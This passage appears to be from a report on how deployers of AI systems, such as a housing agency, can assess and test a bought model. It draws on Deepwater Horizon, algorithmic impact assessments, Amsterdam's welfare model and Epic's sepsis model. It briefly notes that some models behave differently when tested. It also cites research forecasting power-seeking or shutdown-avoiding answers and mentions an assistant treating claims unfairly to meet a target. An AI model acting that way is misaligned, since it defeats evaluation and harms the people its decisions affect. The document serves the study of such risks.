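MMS didn't require a second ram. From 2003 it required each company to show in its permit application that the ram could cut the pipe in use. Frank Patton, the agency's drilling engineer for the New Orleans district, later testified that nobody had ever told him to look for this information. The committee also found that companies didn't usually test the rams at the depths where the rams would have to work.

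The most likely reason these doubts didn't affect the spill forecasts is that MMS made the forecasts by counting past spills, and a report on the cutting strength of a ram doesn't change that count. Past spills do contain some information about preventers, since a preventer that failed would often have caused a spill. But only 3.7% of the wells started in the Gulf between 1971 and 1995 were in deep water, so the record mostly reflected easier conditions.

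MMS had also studied deepwater risks directly, and its 2000 assessment recommended more research on blowouts. The managers who approved the assessment decided that drilling could continue without waiting for this research, partly because companies already had to take extensive measures against spills. The preventer was one of those measures, so the agency was treating the device as one reason not to study what would happen if it failed.

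### How the preventer failed

Investigators took years to work out why the blowout preventer failed, and they disagreed. The Commission reported while engineers were still examining the device. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) attributed the failure to buckled drill pipe. Pressure inside the pipe had risen far above the pressure outside it, which can bend a pipe even when nothing is pushing on its ends. The bent pipe lay off-centre between the preventer's blades.

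Some earlier investigators had concluded that the ram didn't close that night. *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (Mufson, 2014) explains that the Board thought it probably did, but that it punctured the pipe instead of sealing it. Others had also noticed the bent pipe, but the trade magazine Drilling Contractor reports that they assumed it had buckled days later. The Board also found several maintenance problems in the preventer. It still concluded that the ram could have sealed the well if the pipe had been straight, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB reports unrecognized pipe buckling added to Macondo oil spill*.

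The Board said in 2014 that the industry was still largely unaware of this kind of buckling. If so, the warnings of 2001 to 2004 were about a different fault, and an assessor who had read them all wouldn't have predicted what happened. But the warnings gave good reason to think that the ram might fail somehow, which is all an assessor needs to know to ask how much oil would escape if it did.

### What an agency had to do when it didn't know

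From 1978, the Council's regulations required an agency to disclose gaps like this in its impact statement, and to obtain the missing information if it was essential to the choice and the cost wasn't exorbitant. If the agency couldn't get the information and wanted to go ahead, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm, include a worst-case analysis, and indicate how probable the worst case was.

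The Council dropped the worst-case analysis in 1986. It explained in the Federal Register (1986) that the requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". This is a reasonable complaint, because however bad a case an agency describes, an opponent can describe a worse one. The new rule kept the duties to admit the gap and to fill it at a bearable cost. Where that was impossible, the agency had to:

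1. state that the information was missing,
2. explain why it mattered,
3. summarize the credible scientific evidence,
4. evaluate the harm using methods that scientists generally accept.

Unlikely catastrophes still counted if credible science supported the analysis. The Supreme Court accepted the change in the *Robertson* ski resort case.

The 1986 rule suited deepwater drilling well on paper, but it applied only to "reasonably foreseeable" harm, and MMS had decided from its record of US spills that a catastrophic one wasn't foreseeable. The agency thus used an incomplete record to conclude that it didn't need to address the gaps in that record. The older rule might have forced someone to write down a larger spill estimate, although an agency that didn't think it was missing information could have avoided that rule too.

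The Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025, including this one. The statute still requires impact statements, but how an agency handles missing information now depends mainly on its own procedures and on what judges will accept. Article 27 of the EU AI Act has no such rule either, so a deployer doesn't have to list what it couldn't find out about the model.

### How close is the parallel?

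MMS and the housing agency both depend on a component that somebody else made, and the people who know most about its weaknesses work elsewhere. But the housing agency's job is harder in other ways. Engineers could raise the preventer from the seabed and take it apart, while the agency can't open the model. A shear ram must cut pipe of a specified thickness and strength, and an engineer can calculate the force this takes. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a model's misreadings. Unlike a ram, some models also behave differently during a test.

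That matters less for ordinary misreading, where the agency has a large advantage over BP. The agency can test the assistant on old claims, while a realistic test of a shear ram would need an out-of-control well on the seabed. The assistant's faults can also show up early and in one family's case at a time, while a blowout preventer may sit idle for years before its one emergency.

Another difference is that the preventer was meant to stop a danger from the well, while the assistant is itself the source of the danger. The match would be closer if the vendor also sold a second model to check the assistant's summaries. The agency would then rely on a bought safeguard, and it would have to ask whether the checker fails on the same leases as the assistant.

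### "The model performs as documented"

A deployer can write this sentence in good faith, and it may be true. If the vendor's manual reports accuracy on typed English leases, the assistant can perform exactly as documented and still invent rents when it reads handwritten Romanian ones. The companies that drilled in the Gulf also had to file evidence about their rams, but it did little good because the engineer who reviewed the applications didn't know he was supposed to read it.

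US law was stricter than Article 27 in one respect. An appeals court held in 2002 that an agency couldn't use an earlier document in place of its own analysis unless that document had itself been through environmental review. Under Article 27, the housing agency can rely on the vendor's account of the model even if nobody outside the company has checked it.

The sentence would be more useful if the agency named the document and the model version, and stated which kinds of claim the vendor tested. The agency should then work out what happens if the sentence is wrong. Suppose the manual gives an error rate of 2% for rent figures. Over 50,000 claims a year, that is 1,000 wrong rents. If the rate is 20% for the 5,000 claims with handwritten leases and 2% for the rest, the total is 1,900, and more than half of the errors are in a tenth of the files. The agency doesn't know whether the rate is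 20%, just as MMS didn't know that the ram would fail. But it can decide now whether its caseworkers could cope with 1,900 errors. If they couldn't, it has a reason to check a few hundred of the handwritten leases before it switches the assistant on.

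## What have algorithmic impact assessments found so far?

The legal duty to complete a FRIA doesn't apply yet, but governments and companies have been writing assessments of their algorithms for several years. The public record is small, and much of it concerns whether organisations completed the paperwork. In the best-documented case, Amsterdam officials followed almost all the usual advice on assessing a welfare model, and they found its serious faults when they ran it on real applications.

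### The proposal and its early critics

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early proposal written for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. It adapts the environmental impact statement to algorithmic systems used by public agencies. Before acquiring a system, an agency would tell the public about it, assess it for inaccuracy, bias and harm, and invite comments. The agency would also plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running.

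Under this plan, the housing agency would have to finish its review before signing the contract. Article 27 requires the review to be finished only before first use, and it gives outside researchers no access.

In a 2021 article, Selbst identified two purposes of these assessments. The first is to make the people who build a system think about its effects while they can still change it. The second is to leave a record that lawmakers and the public can learn from. Firms hold the information and expertise, so they will carry out the assessments themselves, and Selbst expected the first purpose to succeed only in firms that want to do more than comply. He thought the record could be useful whatever the firm's motives. Selbst was writing about firms that build systems. A deployer is worse placed to achieve either purpose, because it can't redesign the model and someone else holds much of the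 record.

In Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), Moss, Metcalf and colleagues distinguish an impact, which an assessor has chosen to measure, from the harm that people suffer. A hiring tool's error rates for men and women are an impact, while the harm is that somebody unfairly loses a job. Measuring the impact can therefore miss the harm. The housing agency's vendor might report that 99% of rent figures match the lease, but the other 1% could be mostly claims close to the income limit, where a wrong figure means a family loses its support. They also point out that a system can do harm while working exactly as specified, as when accurate face recognition frightens people away from a protest.

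Christian Sandvig, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, raised a more basic doubt before a Canadian parliamentary committee. He feared that the group of algorithmic harms nobody could foresee was "quite large", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said many scandals had involved results that no one would have wanted, but allowed that an assessment might have made some developers think harder and build something different. His doubt seems strongest for faults in the model itself. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic didn't foresee that they would learn to guess passwords.

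### How Canada's questionnaire works

Since April 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) before they put an automated decision system into production. Departments must publish the final results and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. They fill in the AIA form at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, so the second version should describe the system they built.

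The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 about mitigation, and it gives the weight of each risk area.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
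| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| All areas | 65 | 169 | |

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV. The directive's requirements for peer review and human involvement become stricter as the level rises. For example, a Level I system needs no peer review, and a person has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

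A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. Suppose the housing agency were a Canadian federal department and scored 90 points, or 53%, which would put the assistant at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the assistant would drop to Level II, where it could decide claims without a caseworker. Promising enough other safeguards could thus remove the requirement for the most important one, the caseworker. Environmental assessors did something similar when they reclassified serious impacts as minor after proposing mitigation. The Canadian form is somewhat stricter, since departments should be ready to produce documents that support their answers.

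The algorithm questions have little influence on the result. The worst possible answers to all nine add about 9 percentage points, so a department that scores 40% on everything else stays at Level II however it answers these questions.

The instructions for unknown answers matter more to a deployer. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but very lenient for risk questions. If the lowest score means that the algorithm doesn't keep learning in use, a department that can't find out gets the same score as one that has confirmed it doesn't. A product can therefore look safer on the form when its vendor discloses less. The rule is understandable in a first draft, when much of the design is unsettled, but it makes little sense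 in the final version.

### One assessment, part by part

In March 2026, Canada's procurement department published an AIA for a tool called the Compensation Virtual Assistant. Advisors who handle federal employees' pay use it to search collective agreements and pay rules. The tool checks each question against approved policies and writes a summary with links to the original document, according to the catalogue entry, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026).

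The housing agency's assistant does something similar and could fail in the same way. An advisor might ask about overtime for a nurse and get a confidently worded summary of the rate in a different union's agreement. Only some parts of the AIA form cover the system's own behavior.

| Part of the form | What the department reports | How it would help with a wrong overtime rate |
|---|---|---|
| System | What the tool can do and who developed it | Tells a reader whom to ask |
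| Algorithm | Whether the tool can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics | Might help to trace the error, but not to estimate how often it occurs |
| Impact | How well the tool performs for different groups of people | Could reveal a gap between groups if the department has tested for one |
| Data | Measures to reduce bias and ensure accuracy | Mostly concerns the material the tool draws on |
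| Procedural fairness | Audit trails, the reasons the system produces, ways to challenge a decision | Helps to correct the error afterwards |

Most of the other parts concern the purpose and setting, including legal authority, consultation, privacy and the effects of the decision on people's rights. The department also reports the tool's expected performance against its targets. An error rate would fit there, although the Secretariat's outline of the form doesn't mention one.

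The directive separately requires departments to test their systems and monitor the outcomes at every impact level. Canada therefore requires more than Article 27 does, but a reader of the AIA may learn that a department has a testing process without learning the results. In this case, the links to the source documents may be the best protection, if the advisors open them.

### How many departments comply?

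*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum report, counted 22 published AIAs by August 2024, more than five years after the requirement began. Nearly half came from the immigration department, according to the report's web version, *AI Governance on the Ground*. Departments have since published more, including one for the pay tool.

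Whether 22 is a low number depends on how many systems needed an AIA. The public register announced in the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) doesn't settle this. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems on the register, from 42 institutions. That total includes projects still in development and many tools that make no decisions about anyone, so it can't be used as the number of systems that needed an AIA. Departments use 86% of the systems internally, but those can't simply be excluded, since the pay tool is internal and has an AIA.

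The register fields that Das and colleagues describe include each system's developer, users and data sources, but not whether the department completed an AIA. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa had recommended linking the register to the assessments. These are supposed to be on the government's open data portal, but she notes that only some are. Without such a link, an outsider can't calculate a compliance rate from the register.

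Das and colleagues also found that the register's entries describe the technology but include little about staff discretion, training or how departments deal with uncertainty. They argue that this makes AI look like reliable equipment, when it often contributes to decisions that people might want to contest. Their study is about the register, so it doesn't show that the AIAs have the same gaps.

There is some evidence that AIAs serve Selbst's second purpose. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer reads the published AIAs to find out how algorithms affect his clients' cases. Even an AIA that caught no faults is useful to him, because it shows that a system exists and what the department uses it for.

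*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest collection of assessments outside government. Development teams at an audio-streaming company completed these 107 assessments of the recommendation and subscription systems they build. The teams had access to their own code and data but still struggled with how to evaluate fairness and bias.

A FRIA would be better with a question from the company's form, which asked whether the team had measured unequal outcomes and, if not, which tests were necessary and when the team would run them. A team that honestly answers "no" then has tests to run and a date for running them. The study was designed to identify what hindered the teams, so it can't show how much harm the assessments prevented. Ashar and colleagues note a "surprising lack of research on efficacy in scaled practice".

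### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits rather than impact assessments, so it is mainly evidence of how organisations respond when they must examine their tools and publish the results. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for bias by race and sex, post a summary and notify applicants.

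The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate, 0.4, by the men's, 0.5, gives a ratio of 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

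In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audit reports from only 18 (about 5%) and posted notices to applicants from only 13 (about 3%). The others may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls within the legal definition. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish a company that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

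Fear of lawsuits is another reason to post nothing, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. A low impact ratio on a company's website would help a rejected applicant sue, so the published audits probably show more favorable results than the unpublished ones would. In the reports that Wright's team collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

A good ratio can be misleading when many applicants haven't stated their sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes the 0.8 test. But the tool also rejected another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits and found that, after accounting for such missing data, many of the tools could fail the test.

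The city did little to find offenders. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17, according to a software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city received only two complaints in two years, but applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

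European authorities could have the same trouble with FRIAs. They will hear from the deployers that file one, but if an agency doesn't file one for the housing assistant, a family that doesn't know about the assistant won't complain.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applicants found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and focus on those that contained errors.

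The officials carried out a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. *Researchworthiness*, an automatic translation of the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists all three. The officials chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, gave it only 15 inputs, and left out gender and nationality.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded it to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued with it.

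Officials then ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Westerners, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Nationality wasn't among the model's 15 inputs, so someone who read only the list of inputs could easily have missed the problem.

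The city retrained the model, changing how much weight it gave to past cases from each group, and most of the gap disappeared. In internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications. There the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. It also sent more people to investigators than before, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The alderman in charge stopped the pilot that November.

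The city could have partly predicted the excess investigations from its own files. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the score at which the model flagged an application. It has no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the pilot wrongly flagged about 250 applicants, a share similar to the first model's, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged roughly 137 women and 113 men. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, and it might have taken that long to find out whether chance played a part.

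The results also depended on what the city measured. Officials compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and by that measure the first version was unfair to foreigners. But 40% of the Dutch people it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33% of the foreigners it flagged, so by another common measure it was unfair to the Dutch. Lighthouse also checked parents, which the city never did, and found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people and that the retraining had made this worse.

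The written assessments still deserve some credit. Amsterdam's officials had committed to fairness in writing, which was probably one reason they tested for it and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, which used a similar model, told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Amsterdam estimated that its project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city then went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch people more often.

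The city updated its register entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the pilot ended. The entry still reports that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics. That result came from before the pilot, so the entry would mislead anyone who relied on it about how the model performed.

Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and had complete access to it, unlike the housing agency with its assistant. But the city needed that access mainly to retrain the model. To find the faults, it needed real applications, the model's outputs, a few facts about the applicants, and investigators who could work out the right answer, all of which the housing agency has.

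### Has a deployer's assessment caught a supplier's fault?

The closest case comes from Ontario, where a provincial purchasing agency chose suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. The agency gave each bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the results. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that all 20 products the agency later approved had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a finding of "no masses", and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

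Two recordings were enough to reveal all this, without anyone having to look inside a model. The agency approved the products anyway, because accuracy was worth 20 of 530 points, compared with 159 for a presence in Ontario. A bidder that scored zero on accuracy, security and bias could still have earned 437 points, above the pass mark of 371. Doctors received guidance to check the notes but didn't have to confirm that they had.

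This was a purchasing test, not a written impact assessment, and the agency was buying for clinics and doctors rather than for itself. It shows that a buyer can find faults in a supplier's product before it is used, but that finding them doesn't help much if the scoring rules let everyone ignore them.

In a second Ontario case, the province bought a face-matching service to verify people's identity online. Finding the problem required only a careful reading of the supplier's own 2022 report, which described its test group of 214 people as "too small". The ministry hadn't challenged this by the time of the audit, but has since said it is introducing the service in phases and testing it with a more diverse group of users.

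None of these studies and audits describes a deployer whose written assessment identified a fault in a supplier's model before use. This is only weak evidence that such assessments don't work. Most assessments are unpublished, and a deployer that found a fault might quietly choose another product or let the vendor fix it. The published ones mostly come from projects that went ahead, which leaves out the cases where an assessment was most likely to have mattered. Even without that bias, 22 assessments is a small sample. If one in 20 uncovered a serious fault, there would still be about a 32% chance that none of the 22 did.

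Researchers could study this directly by giving 50 agencies a screening assistant that the researchers know tends to invent rents when it reads handwritten leases. Half the agencies would complete a FRIA, and the other half would test the assistant on 200 old claims. The researchers would then count how many agencies in each group noticed the problem.

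## What can a deployer find by testing the system itself?

A deployer's main advantage over an environmental assessor is that it can do trial runs. The housing agency can put last year's claims through the assistant, change a setting and run the same claims again. If the vendor offers a trial, the agency can do this before it signs the contract. The runs cost little, and a few may be enough to find a fault, as with Ontario's AI scribes. But a short test finds only common faults, and a test that finds none can be much weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

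### The sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better when doctors catch it early, so in 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues compared the scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The team measured an accuracy of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Accuracy here means the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is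 perfect.

At the alert level the team examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught involved patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the group an alert was most likely to help.

Epic and the Michigan team had defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and Singh didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would notice and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

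The housing agency could easily repeat Epic's mistake. It has caseworkers' decisions on its old claims, so the simplest test is to count how often the assistant agrees with them. But if caseworkers have been wrongly refusing tenants who are paid in cash, and the assistant refuses them too, those refusals will be scored as correct. To find that error, someone has to reread a sample of the files without relying on the old decisions.

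The Michigan team succeeded using only the model's scores and the hospital's own records. It helped that sepsis is common, that the records showed who had it, and that the hospital had researchers who could do the analysis. A smaller sample would have been enough. About 1,500 stays would have included 100 sepsis cases, giving a measured miss rate of 67%, give or take 9 percentage points. Even the low end of that range is clearly high enough to worry about.

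However, the study came out three years after Epic released the model. It shows that a deployer can find a serious fault in a product whose inner workings it can't inspect, but not that deployers usually find such faults before they start using a product.

### What changed after 2021

Other hospitals got very different results from the same product. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version measured accuracies from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The highest matches the best figure Epic had reported. A hospital could therefore have read an accurate report from the developer or another hospital and still have badly misjudged how well the product would work on its own patients.

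Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

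The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with each site using its own threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, and these made up 10% to 30% of all cases.

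By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first, so evidently not every customer switches after a test result is published.

### How many hospitals test what they buy?

Many hospitals say they test their models. The University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* describes a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with less money or with models from outside developers were less likely to have checked. Hospitals that built their own models know more about them and also tested them more. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* suggests they tested more because building and testing take similar skills.

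The figures improved in the 2024 round of the survey, when 71% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had checked most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% said they had done so for bias. But *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* shows that the question allowed tests on data from the hospital "or health system". A small hospital could therefore answer yes because a larger one in its group had run a test, which isn't very reassuring given the sepsis results.

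These figures cover predictive models, such as those that predict who will get sepsis, and the hospital eventually finds out whether each prediction was right. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) reports that generative AI, which writes text, has since become the more common kind in US hospitals. It is harder to test because a summary can leave something out, and outcome data won't show the omission. The housing agency's assistant produces both kinds of output. The agency can score the eligibility marks much as Michigan scored the alerts, but somebody has to read the summaries to check them.

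### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs in a share p of all claims. The chance that one test misses it is 1 − p. If the tests are independent, the chance that n tests in a row all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the housing agency's yearly claims.

| How often the fault occurs | Faulty claims a year | Chance of seeing it in 300 tests | In 3,000 tests | In 30,000 tests |
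|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

A test of 300 claims will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000. At this agency, the fault will affect about five claims a year, which an appeals desk can handle if the families appeal. But if the same assistant processes a million claims across many agencies, the fault will affect about 100. Each agency could run a reasonable test and honestly report that it found nothing.

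The formula also gives the most that a clean test can prove. Suppose the agency runs n tests and sees no failures. It can look for the failure rate at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time, by setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 300 tests without a failure, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That would still allow up to 500 faulty claims a year. The agency would need 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000.

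A few failures don't give a precise rate either. If 6 of 300 tests fail, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%. That is between 350 and 2,150 claims a year, and the agency would need a much bigger appeals desk at the upper end.

Most of the work in testing is checking the answers. The assistant might produce 30,000 summaries overnight, but if it takes ten minutes to compare a summary with its file, checking 300 takes 50 hours and checking all 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three caseworkers.

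The agency can save most of this effort if it has some idea which documents the assistant is likely to misread. If the assistant gets the rent wrong in 20% of handwritten leases, a test on 50 of them should turn up about ten errors, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 70,000. One caseworker could run this test in a little over a day.

### When 300 tests count as 30

The formula assumes that the tests resemble the claims the agency will receive, that the test results are independent of one another, and that the checker notices every failure. Each assumption can be wrong, and the error usually makes the assistant look safer than it is.

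A random sample may not contain whatever triggers the fault. Suppose one claim in 500 includes a letter in Tigrinya, and the assistant misreads all of these letters. A random sample of 300 claims has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The agency can avoid this problem by pulling Tigrinya letters from its archive, if it thinks to look for them. But it can't pull documents that don't exist yet. If the housing ministry introduces a new income form next spring and the assistant reads the wrong box, testing on last year's claims won't reveal the fault.

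Failures also come in groups. Large landlords use the same lease for all their tenants, and an assistant that misreads one copy will probably misread the others. Suppose the 300 test claims contain ten copies each of 30 leases. If the assistant either reads all ten copies of a lease correctly or misreads all ten, the agency has in effect run only 30 tests, and the rule of three gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%.

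The copies will usually be similar rather than identical. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of ten and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 55 independent tests, and the limit is about 5.5%.

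Grouped failures are also harder to handle after launch. If the assistant misreads a lease that one landlord uses for 400 tenants, the agency could get a year's worth of appeals in one month, even though the average error rate hasn't changed.

Checkers also miss some failures. An invented rent of €740 looks as plausible as the real rent of €690, and someone on the 200th summary of the day may not open the lease. If checkers notice only half of the failures, finding none in 300 tests limits the failure rate to about 2%. If they notice one in ten, the limit is 10%. The agency can measure how many failures checkers miss by planting known errors, as it can with its caseworkers' reviews.

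The effects of these problems multiply. If the 300 claims contain only 30 different leases, and the checkers notice only half of the bad ones, the failure rate could be nearly 20% even when the test finds no errors. A manager who reads "300 tests, no errors" in the FRIA would have no way to know that the rate could be so high.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the assistant can produce different summaries of the same lease. If the agency tests a lease once and the summary is correct, it records a pass, whether the assistant would get that lease wrong once in 20 attempts or once in a million. Running the same lease many times lets the agency estimate how often the assistant fails.

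In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures in live use from much smaller samples of inputs. They estimate how likely each input is to produce a particular bad output, then look at the riskiest inputs. They found that the highest risk in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, so they can extend the trend to sample sizes they haven't tested.

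Suppose the agency runs 1,000 leases 100 times each. The 10 riskiest leases (1 in 100) each produce an invented rent in at least 1% of runs, and the riskiest one (1 in 1,000) does so in 5%. The method takes the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, which is 4.6 for 1% and 3.0 for 5%. The second value is 0.65 times the first. If the pattern continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of leases multiplies the value for the riskiest lease by 0.65 again.

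| Riskiest lease in | Negative logarithm | Chance of an invented rent per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 1.4 | 24% |

The last two rows are forecasts. The agency should expect the worst lease in a year's claims to go wrong about a quarter of the time, although no lease in the test went wrong nearly that often. The real method fits a line through the ten riskiest inputs instead of using two points, but the reasoning is the same.

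The forecasts are useful but far from precise. In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, which would give a deployer false reassurance, but a simpler method was too low in 72%.

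The researchers also tried the method on misaligned behavior. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave it multiple-choice questions about whether it would do things like seek power or avoid being switched off. On single questions, their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But they point out that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question might not match what it does on an open-ended task. For example, an assistant could choose the right answer about closing claims fairly and still close them unfairly when it has a target for clearing its backlog.

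Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs, which the housing agency can't see. Jones and colleagues showed that repeated runs, which need only ordinary access, can also work, but the researchers ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each, for a total of at least a million outputs. Even the agency's smaller version takes 100,000 runs, so the vendor would have to let the agency submit claims in bulk.

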